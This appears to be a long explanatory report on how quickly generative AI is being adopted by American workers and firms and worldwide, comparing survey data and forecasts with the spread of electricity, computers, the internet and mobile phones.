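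All three kinds of figure exist for the United States at the end of 2025. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census Bureau's figure of 18% of firms using AI with 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey and a much higher figure from a survey of business leaders. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) gives the business leaders' figure as 78%. It explains that the Atlanta Fed, which runs that survey, weights each firm by its number of employees, so if one executive at a large bank says the bank uses AI somewhere, all of its staff count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, applied similar weights to the Bureau's own data, which raised the share from 18% to 32%.

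These figures suggest that part of the gap between workers and firms is real, though the St. Louis Fed economists call it mostly illusory. Firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers. Even if all of those workers used it, which is very unlikely, 9 of the 41 percentage points would still come from people whose employers reported no AI use or were outside the Census survey, as government agencies are. Some workers must be using AI in firms whose managers don't know about it or don't count it.

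Gallup says adoption of AI by organisations had grown more slowly than use by individuals, but employers may now be catching up. In Gallup's second-quarter poll, 47% of employees said their organisation had adopted AI tools, up from 41% three months earlier, Semafor reported.

### Seven years or three and a half

Esposito and Zhang count AI's spread from February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, a text-generating model that they treat as AI's first usable product. By that count, 45% of workers were using generative AI after about seven years. Other writers count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which shortens the time to three and a half years. Appel and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2025 that AI had reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five.

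| Technology used at work | Clock starts | Share of American workers | Years after start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1977 | 46% in 1993 | 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 42% in 2003 | 8 |
| Generative AI, from GPT-2 | 2019 | 45% in 2026 | 7 |
| Generative AI, from ChatGPT | 2022 | 45% in 2026 | 3.5 |

AI is therefore either about level with the internet or twice as fast, depending on a date that the writer chooses.

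Measuring AI's spread from 2019 assumes that GPT-2, like the Apple II in 1977, was an early product that people could already use. Esposito and Zhang point out that the widely known version followed about four years later in both cases, with the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in 2022. But anyone could buy an Apple II in a shop and take it home, while GPT-2 came as files for programmers to run, and its writing was too unreliable to help much in most jobs.

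Counting from 2019 for AI and 1995 for the internet also puts AI at a disadvantage. Universities had used the internet for years before it opened to general commercial use, and Fink and colleagues date it to 1983. So 1995 is more comparable to the launch of ChatGPT than to the release of GPT-2. If AI's start is GPT-2, then the internet's is arguably 1983, and the internet would have taken about two decades to reach 42% of workers. AI has spread faster than the internet whenever both are measured from a similar stage.

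Starting in 2022 means treating everything before ChatGPT as invention, not diffusion. That seems fair for office workers, very few of whom had used a language model before then. But it leaves out the years AI companies spent turning the models into a product. Neither date accounts for the decades people had already spent buying the phones and computers they use AI on.

Growth rates can be compared without choosing a starting date. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, the rise from 33.3% to 45.2% of workers over 21 months implies that AI would take about 15 years to go from 10% to 90%. Measuring from the dip in late 2024 gives about 11 years. On the same assumption, the internet's spread at work between 1997 and 2001 implies 13 years. Since mid-2024, AI has therefore spread among workers at roughly the internet's speed. Its lead when counting from ChatGPT's release comes from the first 21 months,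 when a third of workers took it up.

### How much of the working day

Among people who use AI at work, use has deepened only slightly. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which it helped rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

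Assisted hours grew by about 54%, mostly because the number of users grew by 39%. Hours per user grew by only about 11%. If users work about as many hours as everyone else, AI helped them for 4.1 / 28.2 = 14.5% of their time at the start and 6.3 / 39.2 = 16.1% at the end. In a 40-hour week, that is a rise from just under six hours to about six and a half.

Time saved is harder to measure. The researchers ask people who used AI in the past week how much longer the same work would have taken without it, with answers from less than one hour to more than four. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* puts the total at 1.4% of all working hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, or about two hours a week for each user. These answers are rough because few people know how long their work would have taken without AI. The top bracket also groups people who saved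 five hours with people who saved twenty, so the total may miss some of the heaviest users' gains.

Managers use AI less intensively than these workers do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

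### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues also asked workers which parts of their jobs they use AI for. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in his or her occupation, according to an official database, and asked which ones the worker performed and which ones AI regularly helped with. They pooled the answers that nearly 14,000 workers gave between August 2025 and May 2026.

Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority of workers using AI for them. The most AI-assisted task was reading documents to gather technical information, which 61.3% of workers used AI for.

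The pattern suggests that most AI use is still a personal choice. When a factory switched to unit drive, nearly everyone on the floor had to work at an electrically driven machine. If many employers had rebuilt a task around AI in the same way, nearly everyone who does that task would be using AI, but no such task turned up. However, a survey of workers can't detect a task that a firm has handed over to AI completely, because no workers are left doing it.

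Occupation affects AI use, but less than one might expect. AI use ranged from 87.3% of computer and information research scientists to 5.3% of animal caretakers. A common method of predicting AI use from job descriptions put medical secretaries at 61%, but only 16.8% used it. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of that difference. Among people doing similar work, those who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to use AI requires effort up front, and that use will deepen as more people make that effort. But the people most suited to AI may simply have started earlier.

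### From helping to doing

AI companies' own records show how far users leave the work to the model, which surveys can't. Appel and colleagues sorted conversations on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where the user works with the model or learns something. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users gave an instruction and let the model finish with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%, and automation overtook augmentation for the first time.

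That trend did not continue in the chatbot. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly again by February 2026, and PPC Land puts the rise at one percentage point, from 52% in November 2025 to 53%. PPC Land also reports that automation fell sharply among customers who connect to the models through their own software, partly because of how Anthropic classifies their workflows. Such small differences in the chatbot mean little, because when Appel and colleagues reclassified the August 2025 conversations with an older model, automation's share came out at 45% instead of 49%.

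Delegation may also have moved to other products. An Anthropic study of 500,000 coding interactions in 2025 classified 79% of conversations with its coding agent as automation, compared with 49% with its chatbot (quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*). As people take their bigger jobs to agents, the conversations left in the chatbot will be the more collaborative ones.

Bick and colleagues compared usage logs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft with their own survey and found that the four sources agreed poorly on which tasks people use AI for. OpenAI's classification put more than 15% of chats under editing written material, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that list this as a task. Without data on users' jobs, a classifier has little basis for distinguishing a lawyer revising a brief from a nurse rewording an email. Logs also omit people who don't use AI, so they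 can't give an adoption rate.

The most intensive use of AI on record is at Anthropic, an AI company. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff produced more code per person and closed more sales as they adopted the tools. But employees could run several agents at once and still read only one report at a time. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

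Anthropic is a poor guide to the average firm because it makes the agents, employs people who are unusually good at using them and has a strong incentive to promote them. Its experience is more useful as evidence of what limits heavy users. In its case, the limit was the staff's attention.

### The internet's pace and the motor's depth

Individual use of AI has spread like a communication technology. The share of workers using AI grew much faster than internet use did until 2024, and has grown at about the internet's rate since. The share of firms using AI in at least one function has also risen quickly, but a firm can count as using AI if a single employee drafts one advertisement with it.

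AI's share of working hours is closer to the early spread of electric motors in factories. Motors supplied roughly 5% of American factory power three years after the Niagara transmission line and 10% after eight. AI assisted 6.3% of working hours in 2026, which is about level with the motor's share at the same age counting from ChatGPT, and somewhat behind it counting from GPT-2. The comparison is loose because motors replaced steam power, while a person still does most of the work in an hour assisted by AI. AI's share is also growing about twice as fast as the motor's did, at a rate of 0.26 to 0.30 a year compared with 0.14.

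Neither series measures redesign. The early figures for motors include those that merely turned a factory's old shafts, and the hours assisted by AI include time spent on emails that a chatbot polished. The best evidence of redesign so far comes from interviews. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and 58 firms can't show how common such changes are. The Census Bureau has begun asking its far larger sample whether AI has led firms to adjust their workflows, which should eventually give a redesign rate to compare with the adoption rate.

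## What each pattern predicts for AI

Forecasting AI's effect on economic growth requires an assumption about how many firms will be using it in ten years, and one way to choose a number is to base it on how an older technology spread. Economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, have modelled AI spreading like electricity, like computers and the internet, and, in the fastest scenario, like mobile phones.

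### Three histories in one growth model

The model first appeared in 2024, in a paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, *Miracle or Myth?* It multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = gain on each task × share of tasks exposed to AI × share of firms using AI

The model assumes a 30% gain on each exposed task, meaning one that a language model could make much faster. Experiments have found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding, and the OECD economists average only the most precise estimates, in case researchers chose tasks that suit AI unusually well. The model's last input is the share of firms that used an earlier technology ten years after it became easy to use, which was 23% for electricity and 40% for computers and the internet. In 2025 Filippucci, Gal and colleagues extended the model to the G7 economies and added an adoption path based on mobile phones, which reaches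 60% after ten years.

Suppose 35% of tasks are exposed to AI, which is within the OECD's range of 20% for India to 40% for Luxembourg. Then 35 of every 100 hours of work go to tasks that AI could speed up. If 40% of firms use AI, 14 of those hours benefit, and a 30% gain on them is worth 4.2 hours.

| AI spreads like | Firms using AI after ten years | Direct gain over the decade | Gain per year |
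|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 23% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| Computers and the internet | 40% | 4.2% | 0.41% |
| Mobile phones | 60% | 6.3% | 0.61% |

A forecaster who assumes AI will spread like mobile phones rather than electricity predicts more than two and a half times the gain, even with the same assumptions about what AI can do. Unlike the other figures, the mobile-phone figure counts people rather than firms, because the OECD economists had no data on how many firms used mobile phones.

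The OECD's full results allow for gains in one industry lowering costs in others. In the 2024 version, AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of American total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. The upper figure assumes the 40% path and a larger share of exposed tasks, because software built around the models is expected to let them help with more work. In the G7 version, AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual growth in output per worker in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 in Italy and Japan, where finance and information technology make up less of the economy. For comparison, computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year in the United States during the boom that began in the mid-1990s.

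*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to the OECD and G20 countries. On the computer path, AI raises annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. The gains are about 50% larger on the mobile-phone path and about 40% smaller on the electricity path. These differences almost exactly match the proportional gaps between the computer path's 40% adoption rate and the other two rates, so the predicted gain depends heavily on which old technology the forecaster chose, even in a model with dozens of countries and industries trading with each other.

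Gains can also shrink as they spread through the economy. When one industry becomes much more productive, its prices fall and customers spend a larger share of their money on things that are still expensive to make. Economists call this the Baumol effect. According to Filippucci and colleagues, productivity in American computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. In a later paper, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) found that the Baumol effect would reduce AI's gains only slightly as long as workers and capital can move between industries, and raised their upper estimate of those gains to 0.9 percentage points a year.

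### Checking the electricity path

The electricity path starts well after factories began using electricity. The OECD economists date each technology from the arrival of a user-friendly version, which means the IBM PC for computers, ChatGPT for AI and the electric motor for electricity. Motors supplied a quarter of American factories' machine power in 1909, so a figure of 23% after ten years implies a start around 1900. Manufacturers first ran machinery on electricity in 1883, and ten years later motors supplied less than 5% of machine power, so a path starting in 1883 would be far slower.

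By early October 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT's release, 24.6% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. AI therefore seems to have covered ten years of the electricity path in that time. But that figure counts AI use in any business function, while the OECD wants to measure its use in a firm's core work. The Bureau's earlier question, about using AI to produce goods or services, came closer to that measure, and its last result was 10%. If that share had kept growing at its earlier rate of 0.5, it would have reached about 15% in October 2026 and would pass 23% in autumn 2027, five years after ChatGPT's release.

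The OECD's own measure is narrower still, counting only regular, intensive use in core functions. By that measure, about 4% of American firms used AI in 2024, compared with 9% for use of any kind. AI was then probably behind electricity at the same age, but it was growing much faster. Official figures for firms' use rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the United States and the European Union. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that an S-shaped path starting that way leads to about 60% after ten years, like mobile phones. They still treat the computer path as their central case, because they expect deeper use to need large investments in data, skills and reorganisation.

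Spending data suggest wider adoption. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, whose customers have chosen a modern spending platform and so are probably quicker than most firms to buy new software.

The gains from AI are also ahead of the electricity path, if workers' estimates are right. Workers reported that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026, close to the 2.4% that the illustrative calculation gives for electricity after a decade. Saved time raises productivity only if people do something useful with it, and most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. The same executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next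 three years, or nearly 0.5% a year.

### From a quarter of firms to half

A simpler forecast asks when half of American firms will use AI, starting from about 24% in October 2026. If every firm could eventually adopt it, the logistic formula from the earlier curve fits needs only a growth rate. The quantity ln(p / (1 − p)) is −1.15 when p is 24% and 0 when p is 50%, and it rises by r each year, so

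years to reach 50% = 1.15 / r

| Where the growth rate comes from | r | Years | Half of firms by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors in factories | 0.14 | 8.2 | early 2035 |
| Workers' use of AI, 2024 to 2026 | 0.29 | 4.0 | autumn 2030 |
| The internet at work, 1997 to 2001 | 0.33 | 3.5 | spring 2030 |
| Firms' use of AI over the past year | 0.47 | 2.5 | spring 2029 |

The last rate is slightly below the 0.5 measured up to early October because it includes the two surveys since the Census Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence".

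All four forecasts start from the same figure and use the same curve, but their dates for AI reaching half of firms differ by up to six years. The slowest forecast already fits the data badly. The share of firms using AI was 17.3% in November 2025. By the following October, it would have reached about 19% at electricity's rate of growth or about 22% at the internet's, but it reached 24.6%. AI could still take until 2035 to reach half of firms, but only if its growth slows sharply and soon. Growth in internet use at work did slow that way after 2001.

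Electricity's rate also measures how much factories used motors, not how many factories had one. The nearest equivalent for AI is its share of working hours, which was 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. At its recent growth rate of 0.26 to 0.30 a year, that share would reach half between 2035 and 2037. At the electric motor's rate, it would reach half in the mid-2040s. So AI could reach half of firms before 2030 and still need most of another decade to reach half of working hours.

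The assumption that every firm could adopt AI matters as much as the growth rate. If only 60% ever do, then 24% adoption is already two-fifths of the ceiling, and 50% is five-sixths of it, by which point growth has slowed.

| Share of firms that will ever use AI | Electricity's rate | The internet's rate | AI's own rate, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | early 2035 | spring 2030 | spring 2029 |
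| 80% | mid-2036 | late 2030 | mid-2029 |
| 60% | early 2041 | late 2032 | spring 2030 |
| 50% or less | never | never | never |

The last column changes least because, as with the internet, a lower ceiling implies a steeper curve. Lowering the ceiling to 60% raises the fitted rate from 0.47 to 0.57. The data so far can't show which row is right, just as nobody in 2001 could have known that the internet's ceiling at work was, for the time being, near 46%.

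Firms' own plans can help check these predictions, but only about six months ahead. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms in early 2025 expected to be using AI by the summer, and roughly that many were. A comparison by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, reported by TechInformed, goes back further. In late 2023, firms expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter in six months, and it rose by 14%. By the end of 2025, more than 20% expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21% were. Managers have become good at predicting the next six months, perhaps because they are describing purchases they have already planned.

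AI also spreads at different rates in different industries. The OECD's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 7% of European Union manufacturers used AI in 2021 and 11% in 2024. Assuming a 100% ceiling, that is a growth rate of about 0.17, close to the electric motor's. Manufacturers attributed slow adoption to scattered data, high upfront costs, complex rules and a shortage of skilled people. Firms had little experience with generative AI for most of that period, so the rate may have risen since. Even so, the electricity pattern may describe manufacturers better than software companies, and a single national curve averages the two.

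### The case for decades

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and argue that its effects on the economy will take decades to arrive, even if the models keep improving quickly.

Their argument begins with the stages a technology passes through. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn the methods into products, such as an AI code editor. People then learn to use the products, and eventually organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage moves at its own speed, and the economy benefits only in the later ones, so a series of better models does not by itself raise productivity.

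Products lag behind methods because a model that can do a task may not do it reliably. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, uses the example of models that pass the bar exam. Lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions, and a tool that sometimes invents cases is dangerous in court even if it scores well on the exam.

Serious errors slow the spread of AI further, because AI now has to learn from use as well as from text on the internet. A company can release a flawed image generator and fix it next month, but a company developing driverless cars has to keep them off most roads until they are safe, which also keeps it from collecting the experience that would make them safer. According to Narayanan, this is why self-driving took decades, and the same should hold wherever mistakes can injure people or ruin a business.

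People and organisations then need time to adapt. The slides cite an estimate that AI was helping with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours at a time when about 40% of American adults were using it. Narayanan gives the electrification of factories as the precedent for organisations. Hospitals are a newer example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. Demand for radiologists is still expected to grow for decades, and Narayanan doubts that this is because they remain better than AI at some particular skill.

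Critics dispute the last step most. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on AI's power are external to the systems, so better technical design cannot remove them. For example, American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks, because modernising it requires agreement among many institutions, which a more capable model would not bring about. They conclude that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, since it concerns what happens after release.

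That makes the thesis hard to test with news about models, but data on use can test it. The premise about hours is weaker than it was, but it still holds. The Real-Time Population Survey now puts AI's share of hours at 6.3%, which is small but well above the range in the slides. The prediction of "decades" is also less precise than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor call both electricity and the internet normal technologies, but the two imply dates five years apart for when half of firms will use AI. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) argues that people are taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable, which could be true on either path.

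AI researchers seem to expect a long gap between AI being able to do work and businesses using it for that work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large 2023 survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, only in 2116. A year earlier, the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the gap shrank from 104 years to 69 between the two surveys. Small changes in wording also moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. The forecasts are therefore better evidence of how researchers think than of when firms will act.

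### Whether AI can do its own integration work

The opposing argument is that this history is mostly right but does not apply to AI. Factories took decades to exploit the electric motor because people had to redesign the factories, and the motors could not help with that. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft the new procedures and train the staff, so the better it gets, the less people have to do before the firm benefits. On this view, past adoption lags reflect how fast people can reorganise, and AI adoption will depend less and less on that.

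theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, puts the whole dispute down to one question, whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. The blogger has yet to hear a reason why it couldn't, including managing other AIs, and describes how developers could get there. They would pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years, gives most weight to that kind of self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it would still leave the external obstacles standing.

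Having no reason to think AI can't do something is weak evidence about when it will. Adoption lags also include waiting for approvals, which faster work doesn't shorten. Suppose an insurer expects to need 24 months, in three consecutive stages, to put AI agents in charge of routine claims. Connecting the software and cleaning up the data take 10 months, redesigning jobs and retraining staff take 6, and security reviews, contracts and a regulator's approval take 8. If AI does the software and data work ten times as fast, that stage takes one month and the whole project takes 15. If AI also halves the redesign stage, the project takes 12 months. Better models can't shorten it to less than 8 months unless somebody changes how approvals work.

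In the 15-month case the insurer moves 1.6 times as fast. If every firm sped up in the same proportion, electricity's 10-to-90 time would fall from 31 years to about 19, and the internet's from 13 to about 8. These estimates depend on an invented timetable, but they show how much the result depends on the mix. A software company with no regulator might save nearly all of its 24 months, while a hospital might save very few.

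AI could also spread through new firms instead of old ones. Owners of working steam-powered factories had good reason to delay switching to electricity, and much of the electrification of the 1920s happened in new plants. A new insurer with no old records and few staff to retrain would skip most of the 24 months and could take customers from the established one. Filippucci and colleagues list such newcomers as one reason their forecast may be too low. The newcomer would still need a licence, capital and customers who trust it with their claims.

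Kapoor and Narayanan have moved somewhat towards their critics on self-improvement. In 2025 they called it barely relevant because of the external limits. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argued that the framework holds until some discontinuity occurs and named self-improvement as a possible one, but denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. Their example is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They want researchers to ask next whether trials could be made faster, which suggests they think the external limits can change, but that people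 would have to change them.

### Evidence from late 2026

If AI can speed up its own adoption anywhere, it should be able to do so at the companies that make it, which have the best models, staff who know how to use them and few outside approvals to wait for. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that, according to Google DeepMind, AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code. But the company said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

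That is a real difficulty for the view that past lags no longer apply, but the 88% doesn't measure how much work people did. It counts every change that involved a person, whether an engineer wrote one sentence of instruction or spent a day rewriting. If AI cut the human time on each change from five hours to one, the figure could stay at 88% while engineers produced several times as much. The steady pace of progress is stronger evidence against that view, because it also reflects everything that happens after the code is written. But that pace may be changing too. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview published by The News International.

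In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on something closer to ordinary office work. It gave them tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss which findings mattered.

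Epoch AI also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters for theahura's suggestion that AI could manage other AIs, because a manager that can't tell a weak report from a strong one will approve the weak one, and may be especially likely to if a similar model wrote it. Firms would then still need people to check the work, and checking often limits the gain from agents.

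Most tasks don't require a research group's standards, and moving an insurer's records into a new format is easier than deciding which findings matter. But Kapoor and colleagues think it is more useful to distinguish tasks with a clear test of success, where AI has improved very quickly, from open-ended ones, where it has improved much less. In their own trial, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Integration work includes both types of task. Engineers can test whether software links two databases correctly, but no test can settle which manager should answer for an agent's mistakes. AI may therefore greatly shorten the technical part of a lag but barely change the rest. This is consistent with OpenAI's practice in 2025 of sending its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit its models into their work.

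If AI were removing its own obstacles, its logistic growth rate should rise as models improve, whereas an ordinary logistic curve has a constant rate. Among firms, the rate was about 0.5 a year under both of the Census Bureau's first two questions, which supports the ordinary curve. The 2026 figures that Kent Applied reprints are less clear. Averaged over four surveys at a time to reduce noise, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.5% in late 2025 to 19.9% in the spring and 23.9% by early autumn. The growth rate was about 0.4 a year over the first period and 0.6 over the second.

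Critics of the normal-technology view would expect a faster rate, but it has other possible explanations. Prices for business customers fell over the summer, the spring's shortage of computing power eased, and agents became useful for more tasks. Reported use has hardly risen in the two surveys since the wording last changed, so the acceleration may already have ended. Half a year is too short to tell whether AI is speeding up its own adoption or sales were just strong in that period.

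### Fast but not instant

A third position is that AI will spread faster than earlier technologies but still take years to change how most firms work. Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle position like this is surprisingly hard to hold, because their view and the one in *AI 2027* rest on different accounts of how technology affects society, and people who mix the two risk contradicting themselves.

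The insurer's timetable suggests someone can consistently believe that software and data work is within AI's control but approvals and trust are not. Together, these beliefs imply a shorter lag. A contradiction arises only for someone who thinks both that AI will soon be able to overrule or bypass every institution and that institutions will set the pace.

Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, combines the two differently. He describes AI as a compounding revolution that is less than five years old and could take a century. He argues that people have seen few tangible new goods from AI so far and that society resists change more than it did in earlier eras. A century is far longer than any curve fitted to current data implies, but he is writing about everyday life, including food, family and transport, where a chatbot has much less to offer than in an office.

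Under the middle position, AI would reach a given depth of use earlier than the trend alone implies. AI's share of working hours has been growing at roughly 0.28 a year, which would bring it to half of all hours in about 2036. If AI shortened every firm's integration work as much as in the 15-month example, the rate would rise to about 0.45 and the date would move up to 2032. If only 60% of working hours could ever benefit, because much of the rest is spent lifting patients, laying bricks or looking after animals, the two dates would be about 2040 and 2035.

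## Who gains and who is left behind

The dates in these forecasts are for the United States, which had good wiring, cheap phones and millions of office workers long before chatbots. Most people live in countries with less of all three. Even within the United States, earlier technologies reached some places decades after others, put some workers out of work and made a few companies very powerful.

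### Arriving sooner, used less

Poor countries have been getting new technologies sooner, but the gap between rich and poor countries in how intensively they use them has widened. Comin and Mestieri estimate that for each year later a technology was invented, its use outside the West relative to the West is about 0.5% lower. At that rate, if non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1900 at half the Western level, they would use one invented in 1950 at about 39% of it.

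That trend may explain much of the modern gap in income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put only their estimates of when technologies arrived and how much they were used into a growth model, the gap widened by a factor of 2.9, about three-quarters of the actual increase. They don't try to explain why poor countries used technologies less. Poor roads, scarce credit, taxes and obstruction by established firms could all have contributed.

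Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer technologies. They compared how much countries use each technology with the average for advanced economies, after allowing for national income and the date the technology arrived.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average use relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 1835 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 46% |
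| Solar power | 1954 | 81% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 43% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 50% |
| Wind power | 1978 | 99% |
| Internet | 1983 | 44% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 135% |

The telephone has the lowest figure in this table and 4G has the highest, and both are communication technologies. Electricity is about level with the internet. Whether a technology carries power or messages is therefore a poor predictor of how evenly countries will use it.

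The gaps are somewhat wider than the table shows, because each average includes the advanced economies. The average across all 31 technologies is 53%, but Fink and colleagues' separate estimate for developing economies is 44%.

The 135% figure for 4G needs even more caution. Operators in rich countries already cover nearly everybody, so developing countries can't have a third more coverage than rich ones. The figure must partly reflect the adjustments for income and arrival date. It also measures network coverage, not use.

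### Shared masts and cheap handsets

Mobile networks reached many people whom fixed telephones had not. A telephone company had to run a wire to every customer, while one mast serves everybody within a few kilometres. Suppose a wire costs $400 per home and a mast costs $100,000. In a district of 2,000 homes, the mast would cost only $50 per home. Customers bought their own handsets, often second-hand, and prepaid for calls in small amounts, so operators could serve people who had no bank account. Many people in Africa and South Asia got a mobile phone without ever having had a fixed line, which economists call leapfrogging.

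Leapfrogging equalised access more than use. The figures for mobile phones and the internet are 43% and 44%, far below those for the networks they depend on. People who live near a 4G mast still have to afford a smartphone and data.

A chatbot needs even less local construction than a mobile mast. Anyone with a phone and a connection can use one on the day it comes out, and the free versions cost nothing beyond the data. If a phone and a connection were all AI needed, it should spread at least as evenly as 4G.

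### AI users, rich and poor

Microsoft publishes the widest set of comparable figures on AI use by country. In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, compared with 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand (อินโฟเควสท์, 2026). Adoption is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

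Microsoft's estimates of the level of AI use are rough. They are based on anonymised records of activity on its own software, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population. They show 33.0% of working-age Americans using AI, about half the share in the Real-Time Population Survey. The estimates are probably least reliable where most people go online by phone. Comparisons over time should be more reliable, since the method stays the same.

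The first three rows of the table below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the last comes from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). Microsoft's "Global North" and "Global South" are roughly the richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | South as a share of North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
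| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 57% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 57% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 56% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 56% |

The divide between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the South has stayed at 56% or 57% of the North's level throughout. Two groups on the same logistic curve, one a few years behind the other, would also have a growing percentage-point gap while both are near the bottom. At the growth rates in the table, the South is two to three years behind.

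The South may not catch up fully, because only about 66% of people there use the internet, compared with 90% in the North. Among internet users, 23% in the South and 31% in the North use AI, which puts the South at 77% of the North's level, up from 56% when everyone is counted. So around half of the gap in AI use comes from the older gap in internet access, and it will be hard for AI to spread to people without the internet access it depends on.

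### Depth costs money, and so does language

Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, regardless of how much they used it. The amount people use AI differs far more between countries than the share of people who use it. Appel and colleagues found in 2025 that India accounted for 7.2% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot and the United States for 21.6%, although India has more than four times as many people. The average Indian therefore used it about a thirteenth as much as the average American. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times.

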